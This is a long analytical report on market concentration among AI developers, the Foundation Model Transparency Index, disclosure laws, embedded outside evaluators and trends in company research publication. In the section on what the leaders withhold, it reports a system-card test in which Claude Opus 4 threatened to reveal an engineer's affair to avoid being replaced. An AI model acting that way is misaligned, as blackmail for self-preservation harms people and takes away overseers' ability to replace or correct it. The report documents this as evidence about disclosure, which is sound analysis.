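OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips, so ownership has to be measured separately. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google alone owns about a quarter of all AI computing sold since 2022. The five companies' rising share is better evidence of growing concentration than the division among developers. A new developer without its own data centres has to rent from a shrinking group of owners, three of which sell competing models.

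### Capability

The technical lead is the least settled of the four measures. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests of AI models into one score. The top position on that index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median leader held it for about seven weeks.

Repeated changes of leader are strong evidence against a lasting technical monopoly, but they do not show how many companies are competing. Two companies that overtake each other 17 times produce the same number of changes as 18 companies that each lead once. The number also does not measure the gap between models, because a new model can take first place by a margin that no customer would notice.

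A new model takes the lead every seven weeks, and open-weight models lag the top closed model by four months. A company using the best open-weight model therefore gets roughly the capability the top closed model had two or three leaders ago.

Open-weight models account for a much larger share of US businesses' token use than of their spending. Between September 2025 and September 2026, their share of tokens rose from 11 to 19 percent, while their share of spending fell from 6 to 4 percent. Open models cost an average of $0.13 per million tokens, compared with about $0.70 for closed models. The average price of open models fell from $0.45 over the year, while their token volume grew 22.5-fold, according to 财联社's *Anthropic投资人：美国企业的开源支出账单近9成流向中国公司* (2026). Spending on open models therefore rose about 6.5-fold, but spending on closed models grew faster.

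Businesses that use open models generally also pay the leading developers. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* used payments to platforms that serve many models as a proxy for the use of open and Chinese models. In June 2026, 5.8 percent of the businesses that paid for AI used such a platform, and 96.4 percent of those also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. The typical platform user spent $248 per employee a month on AI, about 23 times the usual amount. Heavy users seem to use cheap models for routine work and the leaders' models for difficult work.

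### How two companies can keep the money while the lead moves

Suppose two developers swap the technical lead every seven weeks, and customers always send 60 percent of their spending to the current leader and 40 percent to the other. A third developer that is always four months behind earns nothing. The HHI is 5,200 all year, even though the leader changes seven times. The revenue measure and the capability measure both describe this market correctly.

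On Ramp's platform, the most capable models from Anthropic and OpenAI received 69.5 percent of AI spending in October. A few weeks earlier, they had processed about 45 percent of the tokens, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. These shares imply that buyers paid around 2.8 times as much per token for the top models as for the rest. A small advantage in quality can attract a large share of spending if mistakes are expensive.

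Spending is also concentrated among a few buyers with similar needs. One percent of Ramp's businesses account for 80 percent of what its customers spend on OpenAI and Anthropic, a higher concentration than in any other kind of software Ramp tracks. In October, engineering teams accounted for 72 percent of the spending Ramp could assign to a department. A general capability index covers many skills, but these buyers mainly want a model that writes code. Wang and colleagues found Google's Gemini strong across most tasks except coding, which may explain why Google can lose API share while competing for the technical lead.

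Customers also reconsider their supplier less often than every seven weeks. Many of the large companies in Wang and colleagues' survey still ran old OpenAI models because these worked well enough.

Deedy Das, a partner at Menlo, gave a similar account when the 2026 report came out. He argued that the strongest models receive the vast majority of business spending and that frontier models are extremely hard to build, but that no company's lead is permanent. The leaders' position is also fragile because most of the revenue would move if a few hundred engineering departments switched providers.

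### Prices and switching

Prices have fallen so fast that it is hard to describe the market as a settled duopoly. Du collected 62 prices from 2020 to 2026 and found a 600-fold drop between the launch price of OpenAI's GPT-3, $60 per million tokens, and the $0.10 that Google charged for a much better model in early 2025. He then fitted a constant rate of decline to each class of model:

P(t) = P₀ × e^(−λt),

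where P₀ is the starting price, t is time in years and λ is the rate of decline. The price halves every ln 2 ÷ λ years. For the cheapest models λ was 0.629, which means a halving every 1.1 years, and mid-priced models took 1.55 years. For the most expensive models the curve explained only 3 percent of the variation in price, so Du concluded that they follow no steady decline.

The difference matters because the leaders earn most of their money from the top class of models. Competition has been fierce over last year's abilities, which rivals can copy, but weaker over new ones. In July 2026, list prices per million output tokens ranged from $4.25 for one of Meta's models to $50 for Claude Mythos 5, according to PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026). PitchBook adds that token prices are a poor guide to the cost of a finished task, since a cheap model that fails has to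 try again.

Expensive models can lose their premium when a rival arrives. In late 2024, OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for o1, a model that reasons step by step before answering. In early 2025, DeepSeek released a similar model at $0.55. Du took this as proof that the high price came from market power rather than cost, because no company could profitably charge $0.55 if such models were inherently expensive to run. The price drop doesn't prove this, since DeepSeek may have sold at a loss to win users, but it is what one would expect if o1 had briefly had no close substitute.

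In 2026 the decline reached the average price that businesses pay. On Ramp's platform, that average fell 41 percent between March and early autumn, from $1.15 to $0.68 per million tokens, and a further 21 percent in the month before Kharazian's November report. The drop came partly from price cuts at OpenAI and Anthropic and partly from buyers moving to cheaper models, which some companies made the default for their staff. Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) reported that total spending barely rose in August and September even though token use kept growing.

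The leaders' market power depends on how easily their customers can leave, and the evidence is mixed. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* describes the cost of switching between the two leaders' coding tools as minimal. In Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*, Kharazian relays accounts from businesses that had signed or seen contracts with the two companies. According to these accounts, customers had more bargaining power than the developers, few contracts committed them to unusually high spending, and the developers gave discounts to win their business. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, reported that switching costs were rising at large companies, though 81 percent of those companies used or tested at least three model families.

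*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) studied switching with data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where applications can call many developers' models. New models gained users quickly, but their usage levelled off within weeks. Some took users from rivals, and others mainly brought in new demand. Many applications used several models at once. Fradkin inferred that models differ enough for developers to keep some pricing power, which fits the slow decline in prices for the most capable models.

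OpenRouter's users may not resemble ordinary businesses. According to Menlo, automated agents, which are programs that work through long tasks with little supervision, generate about 80 percent of the tokens there. Ramp's businesses do only 6.3 percent of their weekly AI use on Sundays, about the same as the Sunday share of their card purchases, so people at work seem to start most of it. Changing the model name in a program is probably easier than retraining office staff to use a different model.

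### New entrants and the cost of entry

SpaceXAI is the clearest recent entrant among business suppliers. Its share of paying businesses on Ramp rose from 4.1 to 6.3 percent in October, and Kharazian expects a three-way race that will push prices down further. If a third supplier took a fifth of the API market equally from Anthropic and OpenAI, Menlo's HHI would fall from about 4,070 to 3,000. SpaceXAI is far below that share, and most of its new customers may be spending very little.

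The cost of competing at this level keeps rising. Epoch AI reported in its study of chip users that OpenAI had committed to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. About half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to research and training. If the same share did in 2026, its fixed cost would be $25 billion before salaries. At a 50 percent gross margin, a company with that fixed cost would need $50 billion in sales to break even, so a $200 billion market could support four such companies. Four is a generous estimate because OpenAI also pays to serve free users and much of the $200 billion goes to sellers of applications.

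OpenAI expected only $35 billion of revenue in 2026. Freedom Bunker, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that the company had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in the third quarter and was struggling to close a $20 billion funding round. Investors are therefore funding more frontier developers than sales can support. If they stop, concentration could rise quickly without any merger.

Cheaper training could lower the barrier to entry. Du estimated that training cost $5.4 million for DeepSeek-V3 and $340 million for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. He attributed the 63-fold gap to a more efficient design, not cheaper chips. Such comparisons understate the cost of entry. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs, and the same pattern appeared at other laboratories.

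Prices can fall while costs rise because it is easy to enter the market for cheap, capable models but difficult to enter nearer the top. Chinese developers entered the cheaper market and took 89 percent of US business spending on open models. SpaceXAI is entering nearer the top with its parent company's money and data centres full of its own chips. Mistral has neither, and fewer than 1 percent of US businesses are its customers. Ramp sees little demand for it even among multinationals with offices in Europe.

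## Audits of what developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and several other universities began in 2023, scores AI companies on how much they tell the public about their flagship models. Few other measures of AI companies cover several years, so the index offers a rare test of whether developers with more business customers disclose less.

### How the index scores a developer

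The index has 100 indicators, each a yes-or-no question, and a developer earns one point for each indicator it satisfies. A developer therefore earns as much for publishing its terms of use as for revealing how much computing power it used in training. In the December 2025 edition, 34 indicators covered what goes into a model, such as training data, computing power and cost; 30 covered the model itself, including its design, abilities, risks and release; and 36 covered what happens afterwards, such as usage policies, customers and incident reports.

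Much of the information in these audits comes from the companies. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) asked 23 developers to report on every indicator, and seven agreed. The team compiled reports on six others from public documents and used an AI agent to look for anything the researchers had missed. Anthropic, one of the six, discussed its scores with the team at length but did not write its own report.

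Two researchers independently scored each company. They agreed on 89 percent of the scores and settled the rest by discussion. Each company could then contest its scores or add information. On average, companies did so for about 19 indicators, and their scores rose by nearly 10 points.

A high score partly reflects the effort a company puts into reporting. The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the other six averaged 25. Companies can report information that outsiders cannot find, but secretive companies may also be more likely to decline to take part. To test whether the gap also reflected a difference in disclosure, Wan and colleagues compared scores on six indicators that a developer can satisfy only with something already public, such as open weights or a log of changes to the model. The companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 of these six points and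 the others 3.5, so part of the gap does reflect a difference in disclosure.

### Three editions under different rules

| Edition | Developers | Average score | Lowest and highest | Who supplied the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 12 and 54 | Researchers, from public documents |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 33 and 85 | The developers |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 14 and 95 | Seven developers, and researchers for the other six |

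The latest edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index is from December 2025. The average score rose 21 points between the first edition and the 2024 edition, which used the same indicators, but much of the rise came from asking the companies for reports. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, found that developers used these reports to publish new facts on an average of 16.6 indicators. The new facts added 14 points to the average score, about two-thirds of the rise.

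Only nine indicators stayed the same in 2025. The team wrote 55 new ones and made the other 36 by rewording, splitting or merging old ones. Some became stricter. For example, a developer could once earn a point for vaguely describing its model's abilities, but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have.

The companies scored also changed between the 2024 and 2025 editions. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell from 55 to 49. The five developers that left after 2024 had averaged about 63, while the four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged about 22. This change in companies accounts for roughly 11 of the 17 points by which the overall average fell. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) cited the whole fall as evidence that disclosure had declined.

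Six companies have a score in every edition.

| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Average | 36 | 54 | 43 |

Stricter indicators could explain the losses of a few points at Anthropic, Google and Amazon. They don't explain Meta's 29-point loss well, because IBM gained 31 points under the same rules.

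Some companies also stopped publishing facts they had disclosed before. OpenAI no longer named the company that supplied its computing. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, stopped disclosing the size of its training data and the amount of computing it had used. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and Google released its documents on Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers questioned it, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). These cases are better evidence of growing secrecy than the fall in the average is.

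### Do business customers make developers less open?

Wan and colleagues sorted the 13 developers by what they sell. They counted a company as a business seller if it offered its flagship model through an API but had no consumer app, and as a consumer seller if it had only the app.

| What the developer offers | Developers and scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| API only | IBM 95, Writer 72, AI21 Labs 66, Amazon 39 | 68 |
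| API and consumer app | Anthropic 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32, Alibaba 26, Mistral 18, xAI 14 | 30 |
| Consumer app only | Meta 31, Midjourney 14 | 22.5 |

If business customers generally made developers secretive, the developers most focused on those customers should have scored lowest. Wan and colleagues suggest that business buyers want more information because they take on some of the model's risks when they build on it. IBM advertises its models to companies by contrasting them with models that other developers trained on pirated data.

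The gap was widest on data, computing and other inputs, where the business sellers earned about five times as many points as the rest. Buyers have a reason to ask where the data came from, since a copyright dispute could involve them too.

The result is weaker evidence about frontier developers than the averages make it seem. IBM said its model cost about $10 million, and Writer, which sells AI tools to companies, said its model cost $7 million to $8 million. Frontier developers would gain little from copying either model, so IBM and Writer lose less than a frontier developer would by describing how they trained them.

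The team's method of collecting information also favours the business sellers, all four of which wrote their own reports. Among the companies with both an API and an app, only Google and OpenAI wrote their own, and their average score was 38. Comparing the business sellers with only these two reduces the gap from 38 points to 30. The 2025 rules also give developers a point for explaining that another party holds the information. IBM and Writer told the team that they lack data on how their customers use the models, which may have helped them score 80 and 100 percent on usage data, where the average was 25 percent.

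Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia, which also sell to businesses, declined to take part. One of the companies that declined told the team that this type of transparency was not appropriate for a company focused on enterprises. The four business sellers in the sample may therefore be unusually open.

A comparison of Anthropic and OpenAI avoids some of these problems because both train frontier models. Anthropic depends more on business customers and scored 11 points higher, even though OpenAI wrote its own report. Anthropic satisfied every indicator that OpenAI did except two, one on rewards for finding security flaws and one on deleting user data. The difference is some evidence against the claim, but one pair of companies cannot settle the question.

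### Open weights do not guarantee disclosure

The five developers with open-weight flagship models averaged 50 points in 2025, and the eight with closed models averaged 35. This lead came entirely from IBM and AI21 Labs. The other three open developers, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, averaged 30, the same as the closed developers when Writer is excluded.

Releasing weights reveals a model's design. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta each scored 75 percent on basic facts about the model, such as its size and architecture, while OpenAI and Google scored zero. But the weights don't reveal what data the developer used or what risks it tested for. DeepSeek earned no points for monitoring its model after release. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the description of training data required by the standard definition of open-source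 AI.

The index also has only a few indicators for publishing methods, so a company could publish a valuable new training technique and still get a low score.

### What the leaders withhold

The leading developers disclose far more about their models' risks than about how they built them. The table shows the share of indicators that IBM and three frontier developers met in 2025.

| Topic | IBM | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Average of all 13 |
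|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the data came from | 100% | 25% | 8% | 33% | 31% |
| Size and content of the data | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 15% |
| Computing power | 100% | 0% | 0% | 11% | 26% |
| Design of the model | 100% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 38% |
| Risks | 100% | 60% | 60% | 20% | 32% |
| Safeguards in the model | 80% | 80% | 80% | 40% | 37% |

Anthropic and OpenAI publish most of their risk information in system cards, which include some unflattering results. Anthropic reported in its May 2025 card for Claude 4 that, in one test with invented company emails, Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal an engineer's affair in 84 percent of runs to avoid being replaced by a model with the same values. Anthropic also published advice from Apollo Research, an outside testing group, not to release an early version of the model. OpenAI reported in its April 2025 card for o3 that the model gave false answers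 to 33 percent of a set of questions about people, about twice the rate of the older o1.

Both companies described their training data only in broad categories, such as public web pages, material from other companies, and text from users or paid workers. Neither disclosed the number of parameters or the amount of computing used.

Competition explains this contrast well, since a rival gains little from reading about blackmail or false answers. This explanation also fits the reasons the companies gave to Wan and colleagues. Anthropic gave the same statement for 27 indicators, saying that it withheld proprietary information to protect its competitive advantage. Google argued that figures on computing and model size could expose trade secrets and help attackers reverse-engineer its models. It withheld details of its data partly because attackers could plant harmful material in sources they knew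 it would use.

None of these reasons involves customers' wishes or lawsuits, although Wan and colleagues count copyright suits among the main reasons for secrecy about data. Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one such suit, brought by authors. A company's stated reasons are weak evidence about the role of lawsuits, since a developer that fears one is unlikely to say so in a public report.

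System cards have gaps even on the subjects they cover. No developer in the index reported how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers cannot tell how much of a high score came from memorization. Only IBM and AI21 Labs published the code and prompts that outsiders need to repeat their capability tests. OpenAI described in its GPT-4 card how reviewers and automated systems detect misuse and when it bans users, but its o3 card contains much less about enforcement.

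### Laws that require disclosure

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, March 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not done so. Four of the five summaries it reviewed met the law's standard, and the one for Apertus, the Swiss public model, earned top marks. Because a small public team wrote that summary, cost is unlikely to explain why the largest companies have not published theirs.

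The law gives developers until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025, but OpenAI and Google have released newer ones. The European Commission could not fine anyone over these duties until 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with Anthropic's revenue of about $35 billion over the year to September, the maximum would be about $1.05 billion, less than Anthropic agreed to pay in the authors' case. A developer that expects a summary to invite such suits could decide that a fine would cost less than the suits.

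The Act requires developers to give other information only to officials. They must record the computing power they used for training and give the record to the EU's AI Office on request, but they do not have to publish it. Wan and colleagues therefore expect the Act to raise future scores mainly on training data.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. They may remove trade secrets from these documents. A separate California law that took effect the same day requires developers of generative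 AI to post a general description of their training data. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours.

The revenue threshold can require a developer in California to disclose more to the public because its sales have grown, contrary to the claim. But the frontier law mostly covers risks, which Anthropic and OpenAI already described in their system cards. It could change more at developers that publish little about risk, such as xAI, which scored zero on that topic in 2025.

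### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI soon made the same commitment. Later that month, leading US developers promised in a voluntary White House accord to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

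These embedded evaluators should see much more than outsiders who test a finished model. Anthropic plans to give them access similar to an employee's, so they can watch training, question staff and examine how the company builds and releases its models. Government testers already see some models before release, but evaluators who follow a model through training could learn why a fault arose.

How much the public will learn is less certain. Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". However, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* quoted unnamed people who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication in early October. The companies feared that evaluators might carry trade secrets to rivals. The negotiators discussed having employees watch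 the evaluators and barring them from working at two developers at once.

Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions. It told Reuters that past evaluators control their methods, their conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it does not ask to approve whole reports but does remove confidential information, and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major cuts.

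Developers and evaluators will find it hard to separate trade secrets from safety findings. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, wants investigators of an incident to study the training conditions that may have encouraged the model's behaviour. Those conditions are among the things developers most want to hide from competitors, so an evaluator could learn why a model misbehaved but be unable to publish the explanation.

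Anthropic's first embedded evaluator will be Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Anthropic is also discussing trials with non-profits, in which the non-profits would use their own money.

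Business ties could therefore weaken this form of openness even if they do not make system cards shorter. An evaluator that also sells Claude to its clients has a reason to avoid findings that would deter those clients, and a company that chooses and pays its own evaluator can replace one that criticizes it.

Staff may also hesitate to talk to evaluators. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed their account and said it was completing contracts with outside assessors.

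## Publication counts and staff accounts

The transparency index has few indicators for published methods, so evidence on whether developers still share their techniques must come from paper counts and staff accounts. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published less in 2024 than in 2023, and scientists who worked there described stricter publication rules. The people and studies explaining such changes mostly cite competition and the push to sell AI products, and none reports that business or government customers asked for secrecy.

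### How research moved into companies

Technology companies are often secretive, but for a decade they were unusually open about AI. Semafor reported in February 2024 that the companies had recruited academics with high pay and a promise that they could keep publishing. Universities then built on the published research.

The recruiting also moved resources out of the universities. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson warned in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023) that industry was gaining control over AI's future. Thompson said the cost of computing was pricing academics out, according to MIT Sloan. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) cites estimates that companies did almost all of the largest training runs, and that papers with company authors received about twice as many citations as other papers.

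Researchers have moved to industry, where the computing power is. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites work finding that about 70 percent of new PhDs go directly into industry. *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, published on Schneier on Security, describes a 2025 analysis of nearly seven million papers. The analysis found that highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry within a year than ten-year veterans with average citations. That figure compares two extremes, so it exaggerates the typical difference.

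Few universities have the chips or engineers to carry out a frontier training run, so a developer's competitors are the readers best able to use the frontier training methods it publishes.

In *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) found that universities wrote more AI preprints, which researchers post online before peer review, than any other type of institution from 2021 to 2025. Universities worked with companies much less often than they would have if researchers had chosen partners at random.

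### Counts by developer

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful publication count for comparing frontier developers. It covers 9,439 generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies and six US universities. Most came from OpenAlex, a public research database, and the team added papers and research posts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites.

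Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for joint papers. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, the company received credit for half of the paper and half of its citations.

| Institution | Citations per paper | Papers | Total citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 278 | 64 | 17,709 |
| Meta | 196 | 64 | 12,584 |
| Anthropic | 131 | 62 | 8,127 |
| Google DeepMind, including the rest of Google | 72 | 969 | 69,453 |
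| Microsoft | 32 | 369 | 11,973 |
| Six universities together | 22 | 3,578 | 78,858 |

On this measure, OpenAI published about one paper a month and Google DeepMind about 15. OpenAI's papers were more influential on average, but a few very successful ones can account for the higher average.

Small gaps in the data change these totals greatly. OpenAlex contained no Anthropic papers, so a count based on it alone would have given the company zero. The team did not collect papers from Meta's website, so Meta's total is probably too low. The data also omitted about 13,000 citations to one OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions. Including them would raise OpenAI's total by almost three-quarters.

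Publication fell across the institutions in the sample between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. DeepMind merged with Google Brain, another Google AI group, in April 2023, but relabeled papers cannot explain the drop because the count combines all of Google throughout. Strauss and colleagues suggest that the company may have held papers back for competitive reasons, and that it was also changing from a pure research laboratory into the maker of Gemini. They took the competitive motive from a newspaper report, so their count is independent evidence of the drop but not of its cause.

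The count ends too early to test the effect of large business sales, because Anthropic has earned almost all of its revenue since then. No comparable count by developer appears to cover the period since March 2025.

A newer study covers start-ups but not Google. In a July 2026 preprint, reported in Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers*, Loisel, Sandoval-Lentisco and Ioannidis examined 317 AI companies worth more than $1 billion each. They found that 166 of the companies had no papers in which they played a leading role. OpenAI received 39.4 percent of the group's citations. It had about 4,500 employees, but only eight of its researchers had written five or more papers.

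Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, came third with 6.9 percent. If Anthropic was in the sample, it therefore had less than a fifth of OpenAI's citations, whereas Strauss and colleagues found that it had nearly half as many as OpenAI. OpenAI's older papers may explain some of the difference. Research databases also tend to miss work that Anthropic publishes only on its own website, which could explain the rest.

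The same study found almost no correlation (0.017) between a company's valuation and its number of papers. Investors do not seem to reward publishing, but most companies in the sample have no papers, so the result is weak evidence of how investors judge the few companies at the frontier.

### Conference papers and what they leave out

The share of experimental papers with at least one company author has also fallen at the main AI conferences, after peaking between 2018 and 2021, depending on the conference. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) measured this by using a language model to classify 56,800 papers from five conferences between 2014 and 2024.

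At some or all of the conferences, this decline began before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and before businesses spent much on generative AI. But the sample mixes frontier developers with every other company that employs researchers. The number of papers at these conferences also grew tenfold over the decade, so companies could have written more papers each year while their share fell.

The papers that companies did publish became easier to reproduce. From 2018 onwards, company papers reported details such as code, data and hardware more often than academic papers did, reversing the earlier pattern. Coakley and colleagues suggest that companies may now submit mainly work that no longer gives them an advantage, and release the code with it. If so, published papers could look more open while companies kept more of their research to themselves.

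*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that industry funded 0.6 percent of papers at top AI conferences in 1998 and 9 percent in 2022, with a decline after 2020. The study suggests that companies were turning to cheaper and faster outlets. A blog post can describe a method as fully as a conference paper, so a count of conference papers may overstate secrecy. However, errors in a post are less likely to lead to a formal correction.

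AI tools have also changed what a paper count measures. Researchers disclosed substantive use of AI in about 1 percent of mathematics preprints in March 2026 and in 14 percent of a sample from the first 20 days of August, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026). When papers take less work to produce, a steady count may reflect less research.

### Google DeepMind's publication rules

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper cited seven current and former scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

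DeepMind had begun delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes one current researcher: "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." Google researchers published the transformer design in 2017, and most language models, including OpenAI's, use it.

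The six-month delay is longer than open-weight models usually take to catch up with closed ones, so it could protect a new method for most of the time the method gives Google an advantage.

Researchers said DeepMind also held back work unrelated to training methods, including results in which Google's own models did worse and research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Gemini's poor test scores would not help a rival build a better model, so concern for Gemini's reputation better explains why DeepMind withheld those results. The company may have withheld the research on OpenAI's models to avoid a public quarrel with OpenAI.

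Google DeepMind told the newspaper that its new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish and contribute to wider research. That statement is compatible with delaying a paper for six months but not with withholding it permanently.

The report linked the changes to Google's "drive to cash in" on AI after investors worried that it had lost its lead to OpenAI. This is good evidence that commercial pressure reduced publication, but weak evidence that business customers in particular had an influence, since OpenAI's lead at the time came from ChatGPT, a consumer product.

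### OpenAI's economists

*Wired* reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the harm AI might do to the economy. Four anonymous people told the magazine that this reluctance had contributed to at least two departures from the economic research team, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. The economist Tom Cunningham, one of those who left, departed in September. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reported that his farewell message described a tension between doing research and serving as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm".

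OpenAI replied that it had hired a chief economist and widened the team's scope to include AI's uses, benefits and effects on society, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. After Cunningham left, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon wrote in a memo that the company should build solutions as well as identify problems. OpenAI also maintained that its economists still published rigorous analysis, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Scrutiny Over Economic Research as Departures Highlight Publishing Limits*.

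Both accounts could be accurate, because a team with a wider scope can publish more papers in total and fewer about job losses. Competition doesn't explain the alleged reluctance, because a forecast of unemployment would not help Anthropic or Google train a model. Fear of a bad reaction from the public, lawmakers or customers would explain it, but the four people did not say which of these mattered.

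The economists had also changed managers. In October 2024 OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which included a group of economic researchers, and moved the staff to other teams (Fortune, 2024). This reorganisation may have caused some of the conflict.

Neither case shows how many papers the companies kept from being published. Seven scientists and four people close to one team are a small part of companies with thousands of employees, and people who leave are more likely than those who stay to be unhappy with the rules. The DeepMind account is stronger because it describes specific rules, includes current staff and agrees with the fall in papers. Cunningham's message matters because he put his name to it.

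### Research that competes with products

Serving customers can also reduce published research, even without a rule against publishing, because it uses chips that researchers could use for experiments. The established laboratories often complain that they lack the data-centre capacity for open-ended research, according to Fortune (2026).

Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. Capacity, a trade publication, reported that the company was believed to be moving resources from long-term experiments to ChatGPT, and that senior researchers had left as a result. It also mentioned that partners such as Microsoft were pressing for reliable AI products. Of all these accounts, Capacity's comes closest to blaming business customers, but it is about which research OpenAI does, not what the company conceals.

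Staff concerns about commercial motives have since spread to the release of models. In November 2026 Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside AI companies, according to Головне в Україні's *В OpenAI та Anthropic побоюються*. Some employees feared that executives would put commercial interests ahead of safety and release too much, whereas the DeepMind scientists complained that their company published too little. Commercial pressure can lead to both, because a company earns money from releasing a model and may lose money by explaining how it works.

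### Results without methods

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing time.

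OpenAI was fairly open about the results themselves. It disclosed how many problems the model had attempted, so readers can see that most attempts did not produce a published result. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI also supplied versions of many proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) notes that three manuscripts without Lean versions had to be withdrawn.

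The company disclosed much less about the model. It did not publish the model's name or the full prompts, though Mowshowitz quotes a line from one prompt, and it published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten families. A mathematician can check a proof and build on it, but a rival laboratory learns little beyond the fact that a model can solve such problems, and very little about how to train one.

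The release also shows that paper counts can mislead. The 722 manuscripts are more than 11 times the 64 papers that Strauss and colleagues credited to OpenAI over more than five years. A database that counted each manuscript as a paper would show a very large rise in OpenAI's openness, even though the manuscripts reveal almost nothing new about its methods.

OpenAI said the release was meant to enable further progress in mathematics. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* described such mathematical results as "an unusual form of marketing" for both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI had spent millions of dollars on computing for the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems, after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) adds that the release could help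 OpenAI's planned share sale by suggesting that its models are close to human-level general intelligence.

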